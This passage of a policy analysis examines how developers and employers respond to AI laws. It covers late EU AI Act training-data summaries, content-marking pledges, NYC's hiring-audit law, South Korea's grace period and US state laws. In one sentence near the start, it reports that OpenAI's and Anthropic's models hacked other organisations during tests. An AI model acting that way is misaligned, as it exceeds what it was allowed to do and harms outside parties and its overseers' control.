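Any change that the code made to how developers test their models would also affect users outside Europe. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already published safety frameworks in 2023, two years before they signed the code. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's powers began, OpenAI explained how its work on safety, security and transparency matched the code. A company can write such an explanation without changing its practices. Both companies had signed the code almost a year before they disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests. The code may have prevented other incidents, but there is no public evidence that it changed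 how either company ran its tests.

### Training summaries that came late

The Act requires model providers to publish a summary of their training data, using a six-page template from the AI Office. Providers must state roughly how much text, image, audio and video data they used, where it came from (such as public datasets, licensed collections, websites or their own users), and how they respect copyright holders who opt out. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary must be public by the day the model goes on the EU market.

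OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after this duty began. Google's Gemini 3 followed in November and Mistral's 3-series in December. In its opinion piece *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), the digital policy group Open Future found only a short general description of the training data for each. All three companies had signed the code. Open Future suggested that they were waiting for enforcement to begin or did not want to show that every developer trains on much the same public data.

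In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for public summaries of training content for their paper *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). They found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI, along with a similar but unlabelled document for Microsoft's Phi-4. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI had published no summaries using the template. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the law required. The Commission said it was willing to impose fines if necessary, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*, but it could not do so for another seven months.

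*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), published in March by the same authors, argued that if small teams could write a summary, well-funded companies could too. That is true, but the small teams had less to explain. The Swiss project used public datasets and ran no crawler of its own, and Bria trained only on licensed data. A company that had crawled much of the web and faced copyright lawsuits took a greater legal risk by describing its data in detail, so it had a stronger reason to wait until it could be fined for not publishing a summary.

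Most of the large developers published training-data summaries in the summer of 2026. Kieran Maynard, who keeps a dataset of the summaries, had found eleven by mid-July, including ones from Google, Meta and OpenAI but none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI (*What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*). xAI published one for Grok 4.5 later that month. On 23 July Maynard searched again, provider by provider, and found six more, but still none from Anthropic or Mistral (*What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*). Both had published by 7 August. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the January study's authors work, announced the new total in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab has since kept a public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*.

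| Date of count | Counted by | Summaries found | Large developers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Blankvoort and colleagues | 5 | Microsoft, with an unlabelled document |
| Mid-July 2026 | Maynard | 11 | Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 7 August 2026 | AI Accountability Lab | 39 | The same four, plus Anthropic, Mistral and xAI |
| Early December 2026 | AI Accountability Lab | 80 | All of these, plus Amazon, NVIDIA, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek |

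Some of the growth is unrelated to fines. Developers released more models, searchers got better at finding the documents, and Microsoft published summaries for many of its older Phi models.

OpenAI may have published its summary of GPT-5.2's training content more than seven months after the model went on the EU market. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) gives 11 December 2025 as the date the model went on that market, but it is marked version 1 and dated 30 July 2026, three days before fines became possible. That may be the date of the last edit, because OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July even though Maynard had already found a summary for that model. But in January nobody had found a summary for any OpenAI model.

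Maynard thinks most developers that hadn't published a summary were relying on a later deadline, because models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 don't need one until August 2027. That can't explain the missing summaries for GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Anthropic's Fable 5, which came out after the duty began.

A missing summary is one of the easiest breaches of the Act to detect, since anyone can look for it and the Dublin lab publishes a list of models without one. Once fines were possible, a developer could no longer count on the regulator missing it. The large developers had European customers throughout the year, but most published their summaries only when a fine was weeks away or already possible. This timing is strong evidence for the penalty hypothesis, and against the idea that wanting to sell in Europe is enough to make developers comply.

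### What the summaries leave out

The January audit divided the template into 242 items, scored each as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and gave the more important ones extra weight. The summary for Apertus, the Swiss model, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Microsoft's Phi-4 document scored 33% and 25%. When asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft answered that it follows the laws on personal information.

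By December the lab had graded 64 summaries. For transparency, 15 received an A or a B, 46 a C and three a D. Most of those 15 came from small or European developers, though one was NVIDIA's. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral or xAI.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 summary received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. It names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but doesn't say which of its many editions OpenAI used. The template calls for the most relevant domain names, but the summary lists types of site, such as academic repositories and government resources. A newspaper publisher can't tell whether its articles are in the training data. As of August, the lab had found no provider that named the specific sites it crawled, and none of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits.

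Some of the vagueness comes from the template. Its largest size category for text covers everything above 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Maynard points out that this puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro in the same category as a Hugging Face model with only three billion parameters. The Commission wanted to protect trade secrets and describes the template as a minimum. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), a paper by Stanford researchers, argues more generally that such rules often miss their aims because policymakers pay too little attention to research on effective disclosure.

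The lab's grades are not legal findings. Its researchers chose the weights and scored optional fields as if they were mandatory. One person graded each summary and a colleague checked the result, which is less reliable than two separate assessments. But the difference between the Swiss summary and the commercial ones is too large for these choices to explain.

The table combines the lab's December figures with the Commission's list of signatories.

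| Developer | Code for model providers | Summaries found | Models the lab thinks lack one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Signed | 2 | 14 |
| Anthropic | Signed | 9 | 6 |
| OpenAI | Signed | 7 | 4 |
| Mistral | Signed | 5 | 2 |
| Microsoft | Signed | 20 | 1 |
| Amazon | Signed | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | Refused | 3 | 0 |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 2 | 0 |

Meta and xAI, which did not sign the transparency chapter, are the only developers here with no missing summaries, so signing the code is a poor guide to whether a company meets this duty. They also have few models on the lab's lists, so their record doesn't show that they are more law-abiding. The list of missing summaries is preliminary, and Google's count of 14 may be too high because Google publishes one document for a whole family of models.

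Anthropic has summaries for Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, but none for six models numbered 4.1 to 4.6. The company apparently started with its newest models and has not gone back to those it released earlier in the year that passed without enforcement.

Anyone in the world can read a summary on a public website, so this disclosure spreads beyond Europe without any decision to extend it. In August the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. By December ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek had published theirs too. The change is notable because all three are based in China, but there is no sign that having to describe its training data led any developer to change it.

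Disclosure outside the template did not improve at first. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores developers on how much they reveal, OpenAI fell 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. OpenAI and Mistral had signed the code by then. The index covers much more than training data, so the declines don't measure compliance with this duty, but a company becoming more open because of European law would not normally lose that many points.

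### Promises to mark AI-generated content

A separate code covers the duty to mark and label AI-generated content. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, just before the duty began, and 266 had by 18 November, according to the European Commission. Of the 266, 103 signed the section for providers of AI systems and 219 signed the section for organisations that use them, so 56 signed both. About half of the July signatories were small or recently founded companies.

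Meta objected to the other code but signed this one, so it evidently does not object to all European codes. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed. xAI, Apple and Amazon are not on the list of signatories.

In *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the European Commission promises that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. This makes their risk easier to predict, which gives even companies that expect few inspections a reason to sign. The marking duty and the fines for breaching it began on the same day, so the rush to sign can't show whether companies cared more about market access or penalties.

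高 reports that OpenAI marks its output with Content Credentials, which record a file's origin in its metadata, and SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google. OpenAI has extended its marking to audio and plans to cover text later. But it began attaching Content Credentials to images in 2024, so the Act can't be the only reason for the marking.

Marking AI-generated images is harder to limit to Europe than a right to delete data. Someone in Lagos can generate an image that a company in Lisbon then publishes, and the EU AI Act can apply because the output is used in the Union. A provider that marked only images made in Europe would leave that image unmarked. This is a good reason to mark every image, but signing a commitment doesn't show that a company does so. Researchers could test this by generating the same image from both cities and checking each file for a watermark.

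The list also includes nine offices of the advertising firms McCann and Universal Media in Belgrade, Podgorica, Sarajevo, Skopje and Tirana, all outside the EU. The firms' offices in Zagreb and Ljubljana also signed, so the firms probably made one decision for the region. Many of the nine offices' campaigns may never reach EU readers. If the offices label AI-generated content in all their campaigns, the code has changed conduct outside the EU on a small scale.

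### Companies that cite the Act

The most widely quoted evidence for a Brussels effect in AI is a 47% figure from an analysis of 2,973 companies worldwide by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of the news and information company. In *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, Hajdari reports that 47% of the companies that mention the AI Act in their public disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU. This is not the share of non-EU companies that mention the Act.

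Only 13% of the companies have a formal framework for governing their use of AI, and 53% of those mention the Act. That is about 7% of the sample, or roughly 205 companies. Around 96 of them, or 3% of the sample, are based outside the EU.

| Group | Share of the group before | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All companies studied | | 2,973 |
| Have an AI governance framework | 13% | 386 |
| Mention the AI Act in it | 53% | 205 |
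| Have headquarters outside the EU | 47% | 96 |
| Are American | 35% | 34 |

The foundation describes the effect as "not yet broad-based" and strongest where companies have the most commercial reason to align with the law. Information technology firms make up almost 40% of the non-EU companies that mention the Act, and one in five American IT firms in the sample mentions it. The data fit both the market access hypothesis and the penalty hypothesis and can't separate them, since these firms often sell in Europe and those that do can be fined there. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in the Brussels Times, lists both market access and the size of the fines among the Act's advantages.

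The figures don't support Hajdari's claim that nearly half of the companies that cite the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. A company based in Texas has obligations if it sells an AI system in the EU or if someone there uses the system's output. Some of the 96 companies surely have such obligations, and for them, mentioning the Act is ordinary compliance rather than a sign of its influence beyond its legal reach.

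Mentioning the Act is also compliance on paper. The same research project found much less evidence of the practices the law is meant to encourage. Only 12.4% of companies have a policy that requires a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those have not worked out how to do the reviews. Thomson Reuters reports that 72% of companies do not assess AI's impact. The project draws on public documents and companies' own survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, so a company may do more or less than its documents suggest.

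Non-EU companies that mention the Act do better than EU companies on AI strategy, board oversight and openness about their data. The gap probably reflects differences in which companies mention the Act. A foreign firm that cites European law in its disclosures is likely to have a large compliance department, whereas a German firm may mention the Act because its peers do. The study doesn't follow companies over time, so it can't show whether any changed a practice after reading the law.

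### AI products kept out of Europe

Some companies responded to European rules by keeping products out of Europe. In June 2024 Apple said it would not release Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, on iPhones in the EU that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires Apple to make its devices work with competitors' products. Europeans got the features on their iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after Americans.

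In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models that handle images as well as text in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main dispute was over whether it could train on Europeans' data under the GDPR. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and 48 other executives, researchers and technologists signed an open letter warning that companies would not develop or deploy advanced AI in Europe while regulators made inconsistent decisions about training data, according to Pinsent Masons' *Let data be used to train AI, EU urged*. Meta brought its AI assistant to Europe in March 2025, at first for text only. A month later, its licence for the Llama 4 models still denied rights to companies and individuals based in the EU.

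Meta's position has since softened. It has published training summaries for Muse Spark, Muse Image and Muse Glimmer, which the Act requires only for models on the EU market. In September 2026 it would not say whether it would release the weights of its newest model, Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Releasing them would not free Meta from the duties for the most capable models, because the Act's open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

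Neither Apple nor Meta gave the AI Act as the main reason for a delay, so these cases are weak evidence about the Act's effect. They show that large technology companies can treat Europe separately when they want to. Apple could switch features on by region, and Meta could exclude Europeans with a sentence in a licence. In both cases, users elsewhere got the product on schedule, and the European rule had no visible effect on it. Both companies later came back to Europe, at least in part, which suggests that they preferred being in the European market to staying out of it.

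A company can also delay a popular feature as a bargaining move, since the delay gives European consumers a reason to complain to their politicians. A later release may not mean the company gave way, because regulators may have clarified or relaxed a requirement in the meantime.

### Preparing for a deadline that moved

On 29 June 2026, the Council gave final approval to postponing the high-risk duties (Stephenson Harwood, *Neural Network*, 2026), 34 days before the old deadline of 2 August for uses such as hiring and credit. Companies need far longer than that to build risk management, data checks and human oversight, so each had to decide whether to prepare without knowing whether the deadline would change.

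There is little public evidence of what companies decided. For its report *EU AI Act Readiness* (2026), the advisory firm Sprinkling Act screened 50 European AI companies in April 2026 against the Act's August deadline. The firm sells help preparing for the Act, so it has an interest in finding companies unready. A single screening also can't show whether preparation slowed. That would require screening the same companies again in 2027.

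The Thomson Reuters Foundation's figures give a rough picture of company practices before the delay. If only about one company in eight required human review of AI decisions and nearly three-quarters did no impact assessments, most had not started on practices close to the high-risk duties. Many of these companies will never sell or use a high-risk system, so the figures overstate how unprepared the affected companies were. Still, they suggest that the original start date for those duties, known since 2024, had not led to widespread changes in conduct.

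Companies can also make voluntary pledges under the Commission's AI Pact until the Act fully applies, according to EUbusiness. The postponement has moved that date to August 2028, giving companies two more years to promise compliance publicly without having to demonstrate it.

There is no good evidence yet on whether companies outside Europe continued preparing after June 2026. A Canadian maker of hiring software has a reason to carry on if a European customer insists on compliance, but can otherwise wait. A company's reaction to the delay may therefore depend more on its contracts than on the law.

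### Other reasons for the same conduct

Several of these changes might have happened without the AI Act. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, promised the White House that they would test models before release and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI, agreed to publish safety frameworks. The EU's code came after both and included some of the same commitments. A developer that follows its own 2023 framework can truthfully say it complies with much of the code, although the code did not cause its conduct.

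American pressure has continued. According to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026), the voluntary pact that the Trump administration reached with technology companies in September 2026 leaves them to police themselves. US state laws can also produce disclosures similar to those the EU requires. California, for example, has required developers to publish information about their training data since January 2026. But companies used the EU template for their European summaries and published most of them in July and August rather than around January, which suggests that California's law was not the main reason for them.

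Business customers also put pressure on AI companies. 高 reports that the law firm Morgan Lewis advised companies using other firms' AI systems to ask their suppliers how they mark content and whether they are relying on the grace period for older systems. A supplier in California that receives these questions from enough European customers has to prepare answers, even if the AI Office never contacts it. But the customers face fines for breaching their own transparency duties, so this pressure also depends partly on enforcement.

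## AI laws outside the European Union

Many foreign legislatures have passed laws modeled on the GDPR, though global websites still track people heavily in several of those countries. Far fewer legislatures have copied the AI Act so far.

### Which countries have copied the Act

Anda Bologa, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, looked for AI laws modeled on the EU AI Act and found few. Peru went furthest, with two laws that resemble the Act and 17 more bills. Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks.

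Bologa counted the Canadian bill as still under discussion, but it had lapsed in January 2025, when the prorogation of Parliament ended all unfinished government bills. Brazil's bill, proposed in 2023, sorts AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk. Industry persuaded legislators to weaken some of the high-risk provisions before the Senate approved the bill in late 2024 and sent it to the lower house. Both countries began drafting before the EU had finished its own law, so the EU model available to them was still a proposal.

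Norway is writing the AI Act into its domestic law, but this shows little about the Act's appeal because Norway belongs to the European Economic Area and regularly adopts EU market rules. Switzerland, which has no such arrangement, chose targeted changes to existing laws. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Japan preferred lighter approaches. Vietnam's legislature, however, passed a law in December 2025 that sorts AI systems by risk, so the list of countries with laws structured like the Act is still growing.

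Bologa collects several explanations for the lack of interest in copying the EU's AI Act. Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin thinks the Act is too complicated to copy, because it combines product safety checks, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one statute. Marco Almada and Anca Radu of the University of Luxembourg point out that the EU moved ahead of international talks on AI. Cost matters too, since much of the expense of complying comes before a product's launch. The EU has since given other countries another reason not to copy the Act by postponing its duties for high-risk systems, the part a foreign legislature would find hardest to set up.

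### Borrowed words without the regulators

A legislature can quickly copy the EU's risk categories into law, but it takes years and a budget to set up an authority that can check whether companies have put their products in the right category. Laws that resemble the EU's can therefore pose very different threats of enforcement.

| Country | What it took from the EU's approach | What it left out or lacks | Status |
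|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | Two laws that echo the Act | Strong oversight, according to analysts | Adopted |
| Brazil | Risk categories | Some of the high-risk provisions | Awaiting a lower house vote when Bologa wrote |
| Canada | A risk-based framework | | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| South Korea | The vocabulary of risk and transparency | Bans, the EU's heavy checks before launch, fines based on turnover | In force since 22 January 2026 |

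Peru may have a well-worded AI law but very little capacity to enforce it. Passing Brazil's AI bill would not by itself create a credible threat of enforcement either. By 2025, the country's privacy regulator had rarely acted on online tracking.

There is hardly any evidence on how companies in Peru have responded. The most thoroughly studied AI law with a weak regulator is a city law that was not influenced by the AI Act.

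### New York City's hiring law

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in late 2021. It covers automated employment decision tools, such as software that scores or ranks job applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection postponed the law twice while it wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, an employer or employment agency may not use an automated employment decision tool unless it has been audited for bias within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the auditor must be independent, the employer must post a summary of the results on its website, and the notice must explain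 which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer has to offer one only if another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If a tool advances 60 of 200 men (30%) and 21 of 100 women (21%), the impact ratio for women is 21 divided by 30, or 0.7. American regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.7 can meet the law by publishing that figure.

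Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. A single violation that lasted a year could cost up to $547,500, but the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. Job seekers cannot sue under the law themselves.

### A search of 391 employers

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits and notices (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The study covered a random sample of 391 employers, drawn from a list made up mainly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, along with popular internship providers. Acting as job seekers, the students searched each company's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes. They did not apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers then checked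 the students' findings and removed anything that was not an audit or notice.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. Some of the 18 audit reports were copies of the same report from a shared software vendor, leaving 13 distinct reports. Even trained students had trouble finding the audit reports, and most of the documents they thought might be audits were something else, such as diversity reports.

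The sample leans toward employers that hire graduates for office jobs. Restaurants, warehouses and shops may use hiring software differently and know less about the law.

### Why a missing audit may be lawful

Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why a student might have found nothing, and they coined the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider can't tell whether an employer broke the law or lawfully posted nothing. The low figures therefore don't show that 95% of employers broke the law.

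| The employer... | Is it breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| uses no covered tool | No |
| uses one and has never heard of the law | Yes |
| uses a tool and has decided that the law doesn't cover it | Depends on how the employer really uses the tool |
| accepts that the law applies and is waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it keeps using the tool meanwhile |
| has paid for an audit and kept the results private | Yes, if it uses the tool |
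| sends its notices by email or post | No, as far as the notices are concerned |
| posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the law requires a clear and conspicuous place |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the definition of a covered tool, which must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

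Suppose two coffee chains in Queens rent the same software, which scores applicants from 0 to 100. One chain bases 40% of its decision on the score, 35% on an interview and 25% on references, so it needs an audit. The other gives the interview 40% and the score 35%, so it needs no audit as long as it doesn't let the score overrule its managers. Applicants fill in the same form at both chains and can't find out the weights. The second chain may have chosen its weights on a lawyer's advice, or written them down without following them.

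The compliance rate therefore depends on how many employers used covered tools, which nobody knows. If 10% of the 267 employers with New York openings did, the 14 published audits would mean that about half of those complied. If half of the 267 did, only about one in ten of those complied.

The employers' replies point mostly to the definition. Consumer Reports, a consumer organization, emailed the companies on the researchers' behalf, and 23 of the 26 that answered said the law did not apply to them. One employer said that it used automated tools widely but, to comply with the law, not for jobs in New York City, which is the same pattern as the Brussels shield on the scale of a city.

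### When publishing costs more than a fine

Nearly all the audits that employers published were favorable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before their search began.

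An employer can have a financial reason to break the law by hiding its audit. A rejected applicant or a federal agency could use an audit showing a ratio of 0.7 as evidence in a discrimination case, so employers with the worst tools have the strongest reason to hide their audits. Suppose an employer thinks hiding the audit carries a 1% chance of a full year's maximum fine, an expected penalty of $5,475. If publishing raises its chance of losing a $2 million discrimination case by one percentage point, publishing adds $20,000 in expected losses.

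A larger search a year later found more audits but the same general picture. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every report they could find up to early November 2024, 44 reports covering 116 audits. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection and some employers had posted new audits over old ones at the same web address. Many audits lacked data on applicants' sex or race, and including the missing people could often have pushed a tool below the four-fifths line.

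They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap overstates the violations, because much of that software may fall outside the law and not all of the companies hire in New York. Still, it is hard to believe that only ten or so of the 500 let an algorithm weigh heavily in hiring decisions.

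### How the city enforced the law

The city waited for complaints. To file a useful one, a job seeker had to know that software had scored the application, that the score carried enough weight for the law to apply, and that the employer had not published an audit.

Mayuga (2025), the department's commissioner at the time, told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department had not received a significant number of complaints, had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and had received no new money for the law. Mayuga promised to continue an "education-first approach".

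In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's public hotline, never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. If most callers are sent to the wrong office, a low number of complaints is weak evidence that there are few violations.

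The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies posted the results. The department had not followed its own workbook for such reviews or used the city's technology office, which could have supplied the missing expertise.

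Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and all 32 companies came from those lists. The department had therefore checked employers that made some effort and skipped those that published nothing. An employer that learned of this would have one more reason not to publish an audit.

In its reply, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed its reliance on complaints on a lack of resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly and track whether employers repeat their audits each year, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to do so, but the Comptroller concluded that it had that power and rarely used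 it.

The regulator has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, covers his first ten months. The department has more money, more staff and a new research division, and algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. WilmerHale advises companies to list their hiring tools now.

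Researchers could test the penalty hypothesis by repeating the Cornell search in 2027. The text of Local Law 144 and the appeal of hiring in New York have changed little since 2023, but the chance of an investigation has probably risen. Finding many more audits would therefore support the hypothesis, though researchers would have to account for growing use of AI in hiring, which would also produce more audits.

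### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's legislature passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. *A window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (Eichen) divides the law's duties into transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety requirements for the most advanced models, and broader governance. Companies must tell users in advance when a product relies on generative or high-impact AI and label output that people could mistake for reality. Developers of high-impact systems must also review the risks, but they don't need the extensive documentation that the EU requires before a product's launch.

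The maximum fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act is 30 million won, about $20,400, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*. Companies can receive it for failing to label AI output. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) also lists disobeying a corrective order, refusing an inspection and, for foreign companies, failing to appoint a local representative.

For the company in Seoul with €10 billion in turnover, the Korean fine would be roughly one 14,000th of the €300 million maximum under the AI Act. If complying with the labeling rule cost €50,000, avoiding a single fine would not justify the expense, even if the fine were certain. The order to fix the problem, which officials can repeat and publicize, is the bigger threat.

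The Korean government will also generally defer investigations and fines for at least a year, except after serious harm such as a death or a human rights violation, according to the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration. Any fine issued so far in that period would almost certainly have been in the news. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes documents in which the ministry in charge described its aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

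South Korea has had almost no enforcement cases, but the ministry has published guidelines on high-impact systems, impact assessments, transparency and the safety of advanced models. Yoo (2026) reports in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* that it also set up a support desk for companies. In the European data on cookie banners, compliance correlated more strongly with published guidance than with the number of enforcement cases.

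Korean startups worried about the law's short preparation time and unclear standards, according to DigiconAsia's *South Korea to enforce world’s first comprehensive AI law* (2025). A firm that meant to ignore the law would have less reason to worry, though such complaints are also a way to lobby for softer rules. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* found many implementation problems after the law took effect. Both accounts describe how ready companies felt and don't measure how many label their output or have finished a risk review.

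Korea did borrow one useful requirement. Its law covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users, and Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) explains that foreign operators above certain revenue or user thresholds must name a representative in the country. Clearview AI had no such representative in Europe whom regulators could pursue for its fines. But the fine for failing to appoint one in Korea is also at most 30 million won, so a foreign company that wanted to avoid enforcement could treat it as a minor expense.

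The grace period could end as early as 22 January 2027. Under the market access hypothesis, companies that sell in Korea should already be labeling their output. Under the penalty hypothesis, labels should become more common around the end of the grace period, though such a low maximum fine might not increase labeling much. To test these predictions, researchers would need to record how many Korean AI services carry labels before the grace period ends, as they did with privacy policies before the GDPR.

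### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025 that contains no fines for companies. It mainly promotes AI research and use. Under the law, companies should cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give the companies involved guidance or advice. The law provides no further step if a company declines the advice, although other laws, such as those on copyright and personal data, still apply.

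There is little evidence of what companies have changed because of this law. The most closely related measure is the G7's Hiroshima process, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI that Japan launched in 2023. About 20 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI, Google and the Japanese telecoms group NTT, filed public reports on their practices under it in 2025. The reports show that some large developers will describe their safety work without the threat of a fine. But each developer wrote its own report, and much of the work had already been described elsewhere.

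Japan's approach could still work if companies depend on the government's goodwill for contracts, permits or support. Researchers would not see this pressure, only polite requests and changes in conduct. Foreign developers that have few dealings with the Japanese government would face less of it.

### American state laws

Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026, require notice about AI in employment and forbid using it to discriminate (National Law Review, 2026). An Illinois employer with a biased tool is breaking the law whatever it publishes, so it has a reason to test the tool and fix it. By contrast, a New York employer may do better under Local Law 144 by never learning its tool's impact ratio. Connecticut has also passed a broad AI law, SB5.

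California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers a much smaller group, developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold.

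Anthropic published a compliance framework for the law in December 2025, about two weeks before it took effect. But Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety frameworks, so the documents are weak evidence that the law changed what they do. The more important change may be that a large developer can now be fined for departing from its own framework, which makes its promises more credible but also gives it a reason to make them vaguer. As with the GDPR, the duties and penalties began together, so the timing doesn't show whether companies were responding to the duties themselves or to the threat of penalties.

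New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. That month the White House also issued an executive order that aims for a single national standard and less variation between states, according to Morgan Lewis' *The New Rules of AI* (2025). Developers that expect the federal government to override state laws have less reason to spend heavily on complying with them.

### Famous companies and invisible breaches

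Large AI developers publish the documents that SB 53 and the AI Act require, though sometimes late, while few New York employers publish bias audits. One explanation is that journalists, researchers and rivals read what a few famous companies such as OpenAI release, while hardly anyone checks the careers pages of thousands of lesser-known employers.

The Fortune 500 figure suggests that prominence and the importance of the market are not enough to make companies publish bias audits. Fortune 500 companies are among the best known in the United States, with large legal departments and reputations to protect, and New York is too valuable a place to hire for most of them to avoid. Yet Gerchick and colleagues could find audits for only about 2% of them.

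Whether outsiders can recognize a breach seems to matter more. OpenAI is widely known to make a general-purpose model, so a missing training summary is an obvious gap, and SB 53's thresholds leave little doubt that the law covers the biggest developers. But outsiders can't see how much weight a bank's recruiters give to a score, so even a famous bank's breach can go unnoticed. The same may be true of AI developers when outsiders can't check whether they meet a duty, such as testing a model carefully before release.

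The two groups also differ in the legal risk they take by publishing. A safety framework rarely gives a plaintiff grounds to sue, whereas an audit with a low impact ratio might.

New York could remove much of the uncertainty without hiring many inspectors. Gerchick and colleagues recommend collecting audits in one public place. The city could also require every large employer to file a short statement saying whether it uses a covered tool and, if not, why. An employer that now stays silent would have to either publish an audit or sign a statement that a former recruiter could contradict.

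## Which AI Act duties can be expected to spread

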